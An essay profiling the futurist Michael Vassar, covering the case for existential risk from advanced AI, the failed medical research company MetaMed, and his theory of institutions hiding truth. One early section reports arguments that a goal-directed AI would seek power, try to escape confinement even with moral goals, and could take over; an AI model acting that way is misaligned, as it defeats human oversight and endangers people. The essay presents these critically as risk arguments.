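# Michael Vassar on failing institutions and the danger from advanced AI

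## The starting point: teaching people to reason so that they would see the danger (2008 to 2012)

Michael Vassar is an American futurist and entrepreneur who once ran the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the danger advanced AI poses to human survival. Vassar has since argued that the danger has a deeper source than the technology. In his view, medicine, universities, the press, government and charities have largely lost their truth-tracking, the tendency of an institution's beliefs and decisions to change when the facts or the evidence change. He says a society in that state will badly handle any threat it has to understand in advance. In Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar* (2015), he said the major catastrophic threat to humanity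 is the lack of "social, intellectual frameworks" through which people could quickly agree on what a good argument establishes.

Vassar was much more hopeful at first. Around 2008, he and his colleagues thought that people mostly wanted the truth but were bad at finding it, a problem teaching can fix.

Vassar has degrees in biochemistry and business, and co-founded a firm that licensed music to film and television producers. The first technological danger he took up was nanotechnology. Big Think's short biography *Michael Vassar* lists papers he wrote with Robert Freitas on the risks of advanced molecular manufacturing. According to an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* in Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future*, he turned to AI in 2003, when he met Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing he had followed online for years. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute with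 the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Vassar was its president from 2009 to January 2012, then chief science officer of the medical research company MetaMed. Later he worked as a business consultant and, by the time of Clearer Thinking's *Preference Falsification and Postmodernism (with Michael Vassar)* (2021), mainly invested his own money.

The Institute had little money. Karnofsky (2011), in notes from an interview with its staff, put its spending at about $500,000 a year and its income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Most of its influence came through writing. Yudkowsky was publishing the Sequences, a long run of essays on probability, bias and changing one's mind, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. The rationalist community, a network of people concerned with better reasoning and the risk from AI, grew up around the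 two blogs.

Vassar recalled that nobody used that name at the time. He was speaking on 2 October 2025 in a recorded conversation with Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was writing a book about the movement. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, and the blogger Zack Davis also took part, and Davis published the transcript. Davis had first met Vassar at an Overcoming Bias meetup after the 2008 Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference.

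### Why a capable machine would be dangerous

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts from how much more capable than humans it could become. Taylor asked Metz to imagine humans evolving for another million years, towards bigger and more efficient brains, and one of these descendants turning up today. It could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and "could basically conquer the world". A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would have a similar advantage over everyone now alive. Taylor said that Yudkowsky's reasoning looks most correct in this scenario, but that the scenario does not describe the present situation.

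Ability by itself threatens nobody, so the next step concerns goals. Here Vassar leaned on the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if it gave every outcome *o* a number *U(o)* and always took the action *a* with the highest expected value:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U(o)*

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The theorem doesn't limit which outcomes *U* ranks highest, so a consistent agent can want anything. In the Big Think video, Vassar claims that such a function picks out some configuration of matter in the universe. He says that unless the builders plan with great care, that configuration will not preserve human values, and a system with enough power will bring it about anyway.

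The last step is to explain why such a system would seek power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro coined the term "basic AI drives" for tendencies that a goal-directed system should develop whatever its goal. Taylor illustrated the idea with *Ex Machina*, a film in which an inventor keeps an intelligent robot locked in his laboratory and later reveals that escape was the task he had set for it. Taylor finds this especially realistic because the inventor did not have to instil a delicate and specific purpose. An AI with almost any goal would try to escape, including a perfectly moral one, which would do so in order to do good.

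Vassar told Big Think that nobody can "intelligently, honestly, and reasonably be uncertain" about the conclusion. That is too strong, because the theorem describes agents that are already consistent, and whether the machines people build will be consistent is an engineering question. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a similar objection in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). As he summarised the Institute's position, a superhuman AI would have a design drawn from "the vast majority of mind-architectures", which do not fit human values well enough to keep humans around. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. They are open to doubt because engineers do not pick designs at random, so the number of possible hostile minds is weak evidence of which mind they will build.

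Taylor also treats the extent to which today's language models have the relevant kind of goals as an open empirical question. Taylor finds an argument about future methods stronger. People try many techniques and tend to keep the ones that produce AIs with larger effects, and an AI with large enough effects would take over. This argument doesn't rely on a theorem about consistent agents, but it does assume that people will keep selecting for larger effects past the point of danger.

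### The premise of 2008

Yudkowsky kept finding that people could not discuss the argument without making elementary errors. According to Taylor, he wanted at least twenty people he could talk to sensibly about it, so he wrote about reasoning in general and put off discussing AI. LessWrong began with a ban on discussing existential risk. Taylor thinks the ban made some sense, because it made Yudkowsky look less like he was pushing his own opinions, and he expected better thinkers to come round on AI anyway. When Metz asked why lessons in rational thinking had led to a fear of AI, Vassar objected that the fear had come first and led to the lessons.

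One exchange in the 2025 conversation illustrates what the lessons were for. Metz compared death by AI with a brick falling on his head as he leaves the house, and asked how likely AI was to kill him that same day. Taylor made a rough calculation. If a superintelligence arrives on a random day in the next hundred years, the chance that it arrives today is about 1 in 36,500, which one multiplies by the chance that it kills you. The figure is a poor forecast because it assumes that superintelligence will arrive within the century and gives today the same share of the risk as a day in the 2090s. Taylor said at once that the even spread was not exactly right. Metz objected instead that bricks exist, while this AI is hypothetical. Davis and Vassar answered that the particular brick is hypothetical too, and Davis added that the same kind of probability applies to both. They were right on that point,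 because being hypothetical is no reason to leave an event out of the calculation.

Davis had made a related point that August in an email to Metz, who had once said on a podcast that since nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis replied that if a forecaster keeps giving things a 70 per cent chance, about seven in ten of them should happen, and that anyone can check whether they do.

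Lessons like these help only people who want to be right. Vassar says the founders assumed that institutions, as well as individuals, did want to be. "The world claimed it wanted to be better," he told Metz, "and we believed them." In his account, newspapers in 2008 often failed to be objective, but no respectable voice openly rejected objectivity. He uses "objectivity" to mean the assumption that people can compare evidence across perspectives, and so tell truth from error and error from lies. The founders' whole plan was to teach people who were honestly trying and failing how to succeed, and to show them that the stakes were extremely high, so that they might improve. The plan fits what Vassar and others would later call mistake theory, the view that bad outcomes come mainly from error, as opposed to conflict theory, which blames groups with opposed interests.

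Yudkowsky expected good reasoning to lead to a particular conclusion, so a student who reached it might have been thinking better or might simply have been following him. Metz asked whether the early readers turned to existential risk because they were already following Yudkowsky, and both Davis and Taylor said they thought so. Vassar argued that people had come to defer to Yudkowsky only because he made arguments that they could check. Both explanations can be true of the same group, and if so, the spread of concern about AI among LessWrong readers is weak evidence that the teaching had worked.

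### Bostrom's route and Yudkowsky's

By Vassar's reckoning, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had been making most of the same case three or four years before Yudkowsky. Bostrom set out to be a mainstream academic and win the argument through legitimacy, while Yudkowsky claimed no legitimacy and told people that they did not need any because they could think the matter through themselves.

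Vassar admires Bostrom's work but thinks persuading people this way took far too much time and effort. In the Big Think video he said that Bostrom had understood the basic concerns twenty years before, and that ten years later the case was good enough to convince any sceptic willing to scrutinise it. Bostrom then needed another decade, the directorship of a prestigious institute and a meticulous book, *Superintelligence*, to persuade a still tiny number of people. By 2025 Vassar was describing Bostrom's Oxford institute as the last attempt at a mainstream institution that took an objective view of the big picture, and its people as "besieged and compressed and timid". The rationalists took up the same message without trying to be a mainstream institution, and so had less need for caution.

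Vassar's view of Yudkowsky is also mixed. He says Yudkowsky earned his following with checkable arguments, but that his fame has since grown faster than any record of correct predictions. Vassar contrasts him with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts sounded absurd, came true (in Vassar's view) and brought him less attention. Vassar suspects that apocalyptic warnings attract more attention than accuracy does. If so, Yudkowsky's large audience is not evidence that many people checked his claims.

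The contrast between the two routes comes from the recollection, in 2025, of a participant who by then believed that the rationalists themselves had stopped thinking once they became respectable. The actual division was less clear. In 2011 two of the Institute's researchers, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to place its ideas in academic publications, and staff told Karnofsky that the purpose was prestige and contact with other intellectuals. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded late that year, Luke Muehlhauser described changing his mind about academic publishing. In March 2011 he had urged the Institute to publish in mainstream journals. By April, having moved to the Bay Area, he was listing reasons against it: delays of four months to two years, reviewers' dislike of anything that sounds weird, and more readers for a good blog post than for a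 journal. Even so, he called the Oxford institute a frequent collaborator and was glad that its prestige could bring attention to a neglected subject.

Two outsiders took the argument seriously but reached different conclusions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did what Yudkowsky asked of people. According to the Institute's staff, he spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal, found none, and became a donor. Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities at GiveWell, had read the two blogs and talked with Vassar. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he agreed that AI carries "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laugh the subject off. But he did not recommend giving the Institute money. Under the post, he explained that he had heard no proposal he could believe would meaningfully reduce the risk. It also bothered him that most of the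 arguments sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts were.

Karnofsky conceded in 2011 that he had seen few decisive answers to the Institute's arguments, but the people best placed to give them might have been ignoring the Institute. He asked for an achievement, such as a patent, publication or commercial product, that would show outsiders that the staff had rare ability. Karnofsky is a poor example of Vassar's complaint that intelligent people will not accept a simple argument until it has prestige behind it, because he had accepted the simple argument from blog posts and a conversation. He wanted credentials as evidence for a different claim, that this team could do something about the problem, and he could not have settled that by reasoning alone.

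### What people said at the time

The recollection fits what the Institute told its supporters on the main point. Muehlhauser said nobody can test an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level, to see how it goes. People would have to get past their biases and predict correctly beforehand, and for that "we need a more sane world". He conceded that many people did not see the connection between rationality and AI, and said the Institute planned to move most of the teaching into a separate organisation. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Jonah S., a critic on LessWrong, wrote that readers there commonly thought governments and academics neglected existential risk out of "shortsightedness", which is an error rather than bad faith. Jonah S. largely agreed with them.

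Vassar's public remarks from those years are mostly about the stakes. Around the 2010 Summit he told a reporter that you and everyone you love will either die at the hands of robots or "live forever", a line quoted in Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*. He told Barrat that building human-level AI calls for much more scrupulous caution than handling Ebola or plutonium. He also told Barrat that the Institute's staff were "the opposite of joiners" and had usually recognised the danger before they heard of the Institute. This fits less well with the plan to teach people to reason, since such people did not need the lessons to see the danger. None of these remarks expresses the belief that matters most for his later thinking, that the world's institutions were sincerely after the truth. The evidence for that belief comes from what he said in 2025.

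Vassar's main project in early 2011 was to set up what he called the Persistent Problems Group, a panel of recognised experts who would work out what the scientific literature had and had not established on popular, poorly understood subjects such as diet. The group would give people better advice and demonstrate that there is such a thing as, in the words of Karnofsky's notes, "skill at making sense of the world". The plan assumed that the evidence already existed and that the public would listen to whoever read it properly. It also relied on well-known names, which is closer to Bostrom's method than to Yudkowsky's. Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme, commented on the notes that the group would also do experiments and free promising young scientists from teaching and grant applications. So Vassar's circle already suspected that the problem lay partly in how universities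 organise research, as well as in how individuals reason.

By the end of the year he was launching a personalised medicine company. Muehlhauser said that Vassar kept the title of president and, at his own suggestion, stopped taking a salary.

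## Medicine as a practical test: MetaMed (2012 to 2015)

The new company, MetaMed Research, sold patients a second opinion drawn from the published studies on their condition. Vassar founded it in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, Nevin Freeman and Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Mowshowitz became chief executive and Tallinn chaired the board. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent*, Vassar said he hoped to "humiliate" the American medical system into giving better care. He told the journalist Sam Frank that the company was "not really about medicine" and that, although it could save a great many lives, what mattered was the signal that reason works.

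### The complaint against medicine

Vassar complained to Big Think that hospitals run like factories and that doctors follow protocols, the set procedures for each kind of case, when they should be investigating. He also said that the kind of research behind medicine's past successes is now effectively banned.

If hospitals are like factories, which handle standard items well and odd ones badly, then spending extra hours on a patient with an unusual illness should often change the diagnosis or the treatment. If doctors follow protocols without investigating, a careful reader should be able to find many treatments that the published evidence favours and ordinary practice ignores. A company that reads papers can test both of these claims, but it would have to run experiments itself to test Vassar's complaint about research, because if nobody is allowed to do the experiments, there are no results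 to read.

In the comments on the company's LessWrong launch announcement, *MetaMed: Evidence-Based Healthcare*, readers argued over some of the medical history. One pointed out that Britain's Medical Research Council tested streptomycin in a randomised trial in 1948, and that the 1954 trials of the Salk polio vaccine included a randomised trial of more than 700,000 children. Those successes came from a kind of study that medicine still permits. Another reader thought that doctors once had less need of big studies because the effects of treatment were obvious, as when a surgeon removed an appendix and the patient survived. Slow diseases such as cancer call for large statistical comparisons. If that is right, medicine moved away from bold individual experiments partly because the remaining diseases were harder, and not only because of the rules.

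There are also good arguments for protocols. A checklist catches steps that a tired doctor working from memory skips. Patients and courts can hold a doctor to a written standard. The rules on research exist because researchers have abused people. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to observe the course of the disease. The scandal led Congress to require ethical review.

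MetaMed's own team accepted much of this defence. In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, Sarah Constantin, a member of the founding team, lists the surgeon Atul Gawande and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer among the company's inspirations. Their work had persuaded the team that protocols such as checklists and statistical prediction rules save lives. Constantin now thinks hospitals have adopted many of the improvements that were clearly worth having. Of the hospitals Constantin knows, Intermountain, an American group, comes closest to running fully on such methods, and Constantin thinks it gets great results. So a doctor who follows a protocol may be using better evidence than one who investigates. Whether the protocol tracks the truth depends on whether anyone changes it when the evidence changes.

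Vassar would probably reply, though this is a guess based on his complaint about research, that ethics boards consider the patients an experiment injures but not those who die because nobody could look for a cure. This argument works to some extent against limits on research, but not against checklists. He did tell VentureBeat that the good doctors are those who feel their residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, forced them to "violate" what medical school had taught them. Here he seems to object more to training doctors not to use their own judgment than to written rules.

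### How the business worked

The idea came to Vassar while he was running the Singularity Institute and Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, had pancreatic cancer. Vassar imagined Jobs gathering Nobel laureates and physicians from around the world to consider his case, and wanted to sell a similar service. The founders also knew of patients who had found treatments on their own. The physicist Leo Szilard designed the radiation treatment for his own bladder cancer. A woman who had lost a fingertip, and whose hospital couldn't help her, read the literature until she found someone developing a therapy to regrow it. These stories show that patients can find treatments themselves, but not how often they succeed, because the stories leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

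Peter Thiel, already a donor to the Institute, put $500,000 into MetaMed. Deanna Pogorelc described the company's process in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians* in July 2013, when it had twenty-odd people. A client first talked to a case manager, who helped find a doctor if the client didn't have one they liked. Staff collected the client's medical records and worked out with the client which questions to ask. Researchers then searched the original studies and reviews of them, looking for distortions such as publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out the rest. They might suggest a genetic or blood test, or design an experiment if the case was very complex. About two weeks later, the client got a ten-page report to go through with a doctor.

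The service started at about $5,000, which covered 24 hours of research according to The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013). That fits the $200 an hour that VentureBeat reported for a senior researcher. A doctor cost $400 an hour, and insurers did not usually pay. Vassar told Pogorelc that the service was for people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medicine, had been disappointed, and would accept that the system is "the level of broken that it actually is".

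They were mainly buying skill with evidence. According to the LessWrong announcement, 85 per cent of doctors cannot solve simple Bayesian word problems, which ask how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and that a test detects it in 80 per cent of them but also comes back positive for 10 per cent of healthy patients. Of 1,000 patients, 8 of the 10 sick ones and 99 of the 990 healthy ones will test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of being sick, or about 7 per cent, and a doctor who thinks the chance is 80 per cent may treat a lot of healthy people.

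The company also argued that doctors cannot keep up with new research. According to a blurb for an interview with Mowshowitz on Digital Podcast, a general practitioner would need 600 hours a month to spend five minutes on each new article about primary care. That is 7,200 articles a month. Certainly nobody reads them all, but doctors do not have to. As one sceptic on LessWrong noted, most hospitals already subscribed to UpToDate, a service that summarises current evidence for clinicians, and it was unclear what a few students with 24 hours could add. Another asked how MetaMed would tell true findings from false ones without repeating the studies. The question was awkward because the company's own pitch included the figure that only 20.9 per cent of the results one drug company looked into had fully replicated. Bayesian reasoning could also count against the service. A reader who had worked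 on the statistics of misdiagnosis wrote that a patient with a rare cluster of common symptoms is more likely to have an unusual form of a common disease than a rare disease.

### What the clients wanted

"It's so odd that this business opportunity was just lying around," Vassar told Pogorelc. It would have been odd indeed if the gains were as large as he thought. He told VentureBeat that someone who gathered all the relevant data could very possibly add 10 or 20 years of healthy life. Value a healthy year at $50,000, which is not much for a rich person, and ten of them are worth $500,000. A $5,000 report then pays for itself if it has a 1 per cent chance of delivering them:

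0.01 × 10 × $50,000 = $5,000

Vassar's supporting figures did not establish gains of that size. He said that doctors miss over 30 per cent of fatal illnesses and spend an average of 11 minutes on a primary care visit. Both figures suggest room for improvement, but neither shows how much a better reading of the literature would improve care.

MetaMed had closed by April 2015. Mowshowitz, who has given the fullest explanation, wrote that the company's central thesis was that people cared enough about their health to pay at least a small fraction of what life-saving information was worth to them. He considers this thesis conclusively false. He sets aside most of the people MetaMed approached, because they did not believe it could find such information. Of the well over a hundred who said they did believe it, most bought nothing. Most of the buyers chose a project far too small for their problem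 and haggled to make it even smaller.

Many paying clients were unhappy with what they got. The company needed more than a year and over forty cases to realise that clients judged reports by whether they looked expensive and showed visible work. One client with a very serious health problem produced an example of what they had hoped for, a colourful, well-formatted packet that was completely out of date and lacked the information they needed. Mowshowitz draws on the economist Robin Hanson's view that health care is largely a way of showing that one cares and is doing everything possible. The accountability that protocols provide also has a drawback, because it discourages departures from standard treatment. A patient who departs from the doctor's advice takes the blame for whatever happens next, so the standard treatment feels safer even to someone who believes it is wrong. Doctors also stick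 to the standard because they fear lawsuits far more than the actual risk warrants.

So MetaMed put more and more of its effort into making people feel listened to, introducing them to doctors with authority (ideally grey-haired), and producing beautiful reports, while still trying to include the useful research. This cost money, and prices went up. Frank reported in January 2015 that a literature review cost $25,000 and a personalised study could cost a few hundred thousand.

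### Why it failed

Mowshowitz's reading depends heavily on taking the prospective clients at their word. He writes that he has no reason to doubt that the people who said they believed in MetaMed meant it. But agreeing with a salesman is free and polite, so declining to pay is better evidence of what someone thinks. If many of these people privately doubted that the company could help, that would explain their behaviour without any special theory about health care.

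Even the preference for grey hair and good layout has an innocent explanation. A sick person cannot check a literature review, which is why they are buying one, and MetaMed was a new company whose chief executive was best known as a card player. Credentials and careful presentation are weak evidence of quality, but a patient may have nothing better. Karnofsky had asked the Singularity Institute for similar evidence when he wanted an achievement that outsiders could recognise. The out-of-date packet shows that such evidence can badly mislead, but not that the client cared more about appearance than health.

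Perhaps there was less to find than Vassar thought. Constantin came to believe that tailoring common treatments to a patient's genes has very little use, because in most cases nobody knows enough about how genes affect the response, and where the effect is known, doctors often run the test already. The team also never saw a clear case of doctors giving an obviously wrong treatment, except where money trouble had forced a patient into worse care. This supports the idea that there was less to find, because MetaMed was looking for people whom ordinary medicine had disappointed and had a commercial reason to find mistakes. But the evidence is mostly about patients with money, and the exception suggests that the worst failures may have been among people who could never have hired MetaMed.

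MetaMed did sometimes find that a patient's doctors were following a standard that the research contradicted. Constantin's examples include standard doses of the gout drug allopurinol that are lower than the evidence supports, and the neglect of mirror therapy, which several randomised trials have confirmed eases pain in a missing limb. Constantin thinks MetaMed was fairly good at spotting such mismatches, but that it is hard to use them to help large numbers of people. This supports a modest version of Vassar's complaint about protocols, but falls far short of showing that anyone who gathers the data can gain 10 or 20 extra years of life.

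MetaMed's own people say it also made serious mistakes. Constantin says it tried to solve too many problems at once and needed far more expertise in biology and medicine. Constantin was too slow to approach prominent doctors and biologists, out of embarrassment at being a layman. The planned experimental programme never got going, so MetaMed did not test the complaint about banned research. Tallinn said MetaMed handled too few cases to learn from them and improve. Mowshowitz writes in *Book Review: Talent* (2022) that the biggest threat to the business he ran was lack of money, along with the failure to raise it and to sell the product at a high price. Poor management could explain those failures, but so could a product that did little good or whose benefits buyers could not see.

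Telling these explanations apart would have required comparing the health of MetaMed's clients with that of similar patients, or asking independent doctors to grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. Mowshowitz believes the company gave its clients good information, but he admits that he is biased and that "we will never know for sure". MetaMed's record is good evidence against very large gains that were easy to find and easy to sell, though a better-run company might have delivered moderate ones.

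Other companies provide only limited evidence. CrowdMed, also founded in 2012, let patients submit their cases to a crowd of strangers online. About 60 per cent of its patients reported insights that brought them closer to a correct diagnosis, though this measures satisfaction more than health. Y Combinator, the start-up programme it went through, now lists it as inactive. Selling to doctors has gone better. According to GV's *A conversation with OpenEvidence founder Zachary Zeigler*, more than 40 per cent of American physicians use OpenEvidence, an AI tool that supports clinical decisions. GV is an investor, and widespread use does not prove that patients do better, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors have no interest in evidence. MetaMed had also hoped to automate diagnosis, but Constantin found that the expert systems of the time needed an impractical amount of human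 work just to frame each problem.

Mowshowitz drew a more general lesson about selection. MetaMed's founders cared about the research and resented every minute spent on anything else, but clients and investors kept rewarding the appearance of good work. After enough rounds of this, he argues, only the appearance survives. He saw the same thing in the people MetaMed hired from outside: unless the company specified a task completely, they did something that resembled it and billed for that. An inexperienced manager might see that in any industry. Vassar speculates that appearance has replaced substance across huge parts of the economy, so that many products are mainly symbols of themselves. One small company's troubles cannot establish anything so broad, and using them as evidence risks making his view impossible to test. If MetaMed had succeeded, Vassar could have said that hospitals were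 ignoring the evidence, and he could take its failure to show that patients ignore it too.

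## Why institutions fail: from honest error to concealment (2017 to 2025)

Vassar once thought that institutions were mostly looking for the truth and failing to find it. By 2021 he thought that they made some things risky to know, so people who wanted to keep their positions learned not to find them out. He set out this view in the Clearer Thinking interview with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg. If he is right, the 2008 plan could not have worked, because lessons in reasoning don't help someone who is safer not knowing.

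### How people learn not to know

Vassar starts from preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's beliefs or wants in public because of social pressure. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people in Eastern Europe had hidden their opposition to communism from one another, and once some protested, joining them became safer for the rest. Vassar says that after a shift in power like this, people change their position together and claim they held the new one all along.

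Someone who hides a belief has a reason not to look closely at anything that might bring it up. Vassar claims that such people come to trust their own senses and feelings less and stop being curious about some subjects, mainly power, and especially how powerful people cause others to have false beliefs. His example of a neglected subject is hypnosis, which scientists have long accepted as real but have failed to make much sense of in 200 years. This example is weak because a subject can also stay obscure when it is difficult.

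Vassar illustrates the punishment of plain speaking with an old Chinese story. An ambitious adviser brings a deer to court and praises it as a horse. He has the courtiers who won't call it a horse killed, because they have shown that they won't support his grab for power. The lie has to be obvious for this to work, because a courtier who agreed with a plausible claim might have believed it. Vassar thinks some institutions work differently. He describes trials as a machine for opposing preference falsification, because a defendant can state a position and demand that somebody answer it.

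Most people risk much less than the courtiers did, and Vassar describes their situation using the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of a double bind. A person in a double bind faces conflicting demands and will get into more trouble by pointing out the conflict. For example, an employee's boss may want to hear about every problem but also want only good news.

The last part of the mechanism is a feedback loop. People who think one person's gain must be another's loss put their effort into taking things. Vassar believes such taking is most of what prevents growth, and slower growth gives everyone more reason to take. People can also profit by pretending the system is fair, silencing anyone who disagrees, and scapegoating those they can't silence. Such a loop is possible, but Vassar offers no measurement to show that it is getting stronger.

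Vassar sorts people into mistake theorists, who attribute bad outcomes to error, and conflict theorists, who attribute them to opposed interests. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read in the rationalist community, popularized the terms. Vassar says everyone is born a mistake theorist, and people become conflict theorists when they see those in charge break their own rules. He says conflict theorists consider it "morally obligatory" to keep others from knowing things that bear on a conflict. He equates the most thorough conflict theorists with postmodernists, who he says believe that people can make you wrong through a mixture of lies and threats, with no clear line between the two. An institution full of such people would conceal a great deal without anyone ordering a cover-up.

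### Are Americans hiding more than they did in the 1950s?

For evidence that preference falsification has grown, Vassar cites two survey results he had heard of through the investor and essayist Paul Graham. In the McCarthy era, 84 per cent of Americans said they felt free to speak their minds. The recent figure was 60 per cent. So the share who did not say they felt free went from 16 per cent to 40 per cent:

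(100 − 60) / (100 − 84) = 40 / 16 = 2.5

Vassar therefore says preference falsification may be "two to three times" as common as in the darkest days of the Cold War. He calls the survey question terrible and thinks the polling methods probably were too, but he argues that both surveys were bad in much the same way, so one can still compare them.

That depends on people having been equally frank both times. Suppose that in the 1950s another 14 per cent of Americans felt unfree but were afraid to tell an interviewer, and that nobody has this fear now. The true figures would then be 30 and 40 per cent, and the ratio would be only 1.3. Vassar's own theory gives a reason to worry about this, because it predicts that people hide their feelings most when they are under the most pressure.

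Feeling free is also a poor measure of what he is trying to count. The older figure probably comes from a 1954 survey in which the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to. Someone who had always kept quiet could truthfully answer yes. Someone who feels unfree may say nothing rather than profess a false belief. A person whose opinions are all popular will feel free almost anywhere.

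The surveys suggest that more Americans now feel constrained, but Vassar's main claim is much broader. He says that by 2000 virtually everyone without a very specific, checkable skill, such as a surgeon's, had to misrepresent how they understood the world to keep a job that paid more than the median. Even 40 per cent is far from virtually everyone. He also points out that US corporate profits in 2019 roughly equalled the total income of the poorer half of the population, but this is evidence of inequality, not of dishonesty at work. The part about checkable skills is more promising because a researcher could test it. If he is right, surgeons should contradict their superiors more often than managers on similar pay do.

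### What Jackall found inside companies

The best evidence that organisations reward ignorance comes from Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988), which Vassar mentions only in passing. Jackall, a sociologist at Williams College, studied managers at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm in the 1980s. He also gathered material at 36 other corporations, which eventually refused him full access, and studied 18 whistleblowers (Jackall, 2009, *Moral Mazes Redux*). His book quotes a former vice-president for whom doing right at work meant giving "the guy above you" whatever he wanted. People now use "moral maze" for an organisation in which managers advance by pleasing superiors and avoiding blame more than by doing the work well.

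Jackall describes a routine that lets a manager avoid knowing something. A boss who has already chosen a solution asks a subordinate for his best thinking on the problem. When the report arrives, the boss says the subordinate can do better. This goes on until the subordinate has worked out every detail of the boss's plan. The boss has avoided learning exactly what damage the plan will do, so if it goes wrong, he can truthfully say he didn't know. Jackall says pushing details down this way relieves superiors of "guilty knowledge".

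Blame shifts just as easily. After an industrial process failed at a cost of nearly $50 million, Jackall found the research staff blaming the way the engineers had built it and the engineers blaming the research. He told a journal editor, in Laroche and Jackall (2006), that big corporations have no system at all for tracking credit or blame. Three years later he said, more cautiously, that few bureaucracies have a formal one. Without such a system, ambitious managers can "outrun their mistakes" by moving up before the consequences appear, and some gain the authority to blame others for those mistakes.

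Vassar told Greenberg that *Moral Mazes* is "very heavily about making people feel comfortable". That is a fair description, since Jackall writes that in big organisations only people who let their peers and superiors feel "morally comfortable" have a chance of surviving upheavals. Vassar says nothing more about the book in the interview.

Jackall's fieldwork shows that these habits exist and how they work, but not how common they are, because he had three main sites and no sample of well-run companies to compare them with. In 1988 he wrote that managers' experiences would be familiar to people in the academy, medicine, science and politics. By 2006 he was saying that universities show identical patterns, and in 2009 he added big-city mayors and Washington insiders. He did not back these broader claims with research comparable to his work in companies, and many of his university examples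 are complaints about left-wing politics on campus. He also told Laroche it was still an open question whether personal ties matter as much in decentralised organisations.

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 supports only part of Vassar's view. Jackall says that anyone with inside knowledge knew or should have known that something was terribly wrong, and that they carried on because they faced short-term pressure without accountability. But he adds that a young journalist, Bethany McLean, saw after a quick review that the numbers didn't add up. Vassar counts the press among the institutions that have stopped tracking the truth, but in this case a journalist found what people inside the company had reasons to overlook.

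Zvi Mowshowitz, who had run MetaMed, turned Jackall's observations into a general theory in a long series of essays he finished in 2020. He argued that far more managers want promotion than can get it, so they compete until they have given up everything that doesn't help them rise. Some readers objected that competition between companies should destroy mazes, because customers won't pay for office politics. They said that restaurants, for example, compete fiercely and have little of it. Mowshowitz replied that he had meant competition between people within an organisation. Both sides could be right, in which case the worst mazes should be in organisations that can't easily fail, such as monopolies and government departments.

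Mowshowitz also thinks some powerful people oppose everything of value by instinct, without working out what they would gain. He admitted he had not found a way to explain this without sounding crazy. The claim goes well beyond Jackall, who describes managers as mostly ambitious and careful. Mowshowitz still ended hopefully, writing that most of the world is better off than ever because things that get bad enough eventually die and better ones replace them.

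Benjamin Hoffman, another writer in the rationalist community, argues in the essay *Can Crimes Be Discussed Literally?* that words like "lie" and "crime" are used both to describe an act and to call for an attack on whoever did it, so people avoid using them for dishonest things that everybody does. This leaves no short, neutral way to say, for example, that a hospital system tends to produce false statistics. In another essay, Hoffman suggests that people who are ashamed of what they have done form coalitions because they all have an interest in hiding information. That would explain concealment among equals, where there is no boss to please.

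Vassar did not originate the theory of mazes. Jackall did the research in the 1980s, and Mowshowitz published his essays before the 2021 interview. Hoffman's association with Vassar doesn't establish which of them thought of what, though people online often discuss Hoffman's essays as if they expressed Vassar's views. In the interview, Vassar mainly adds the claim that people who falsify their preferences avoid learning about power. This claim builds on Kuran, who had argued that public pretence also damages what people know in private.

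### Two readings of *My IRB Nightmare*

In 2017 Alexander published *My IRB Nightmare*, an account of trying to get a small study past the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on human subjects, at a hospital where he worked. Doctors there were diagnosing bipolar disorder with a screening questionnaire that came with a warning not to use it that way, and he wanted to find out how well it worked. The board insisted that patients sign their consent forms in pen, but the psychiatric ward didn't allow them pens in case they hurt themselves. After many such obstacles, Alexander gave up. In his telling, a bureaucracy applied its rules to a harmless study without asking whether they made sense. He added that large organisations can hire staff to fill in the forms, so the burden falls on everybody else.

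Vassar thinks the hospital was protecting itself. He told Greenberg that the article describes "somewhat spontaneous large-scale coordination" to stop the study. He says the study could have exposed wrong diagnoses that led doctors to medicate people and confine them against their will, which he considers a serious crime. By his account, some of the people who reviewed the study were not licensed to do so. He says most of the staff tried to believe they were keeping Alexander out of trouble, and he doesn't think they saw themselves as covering anything up.

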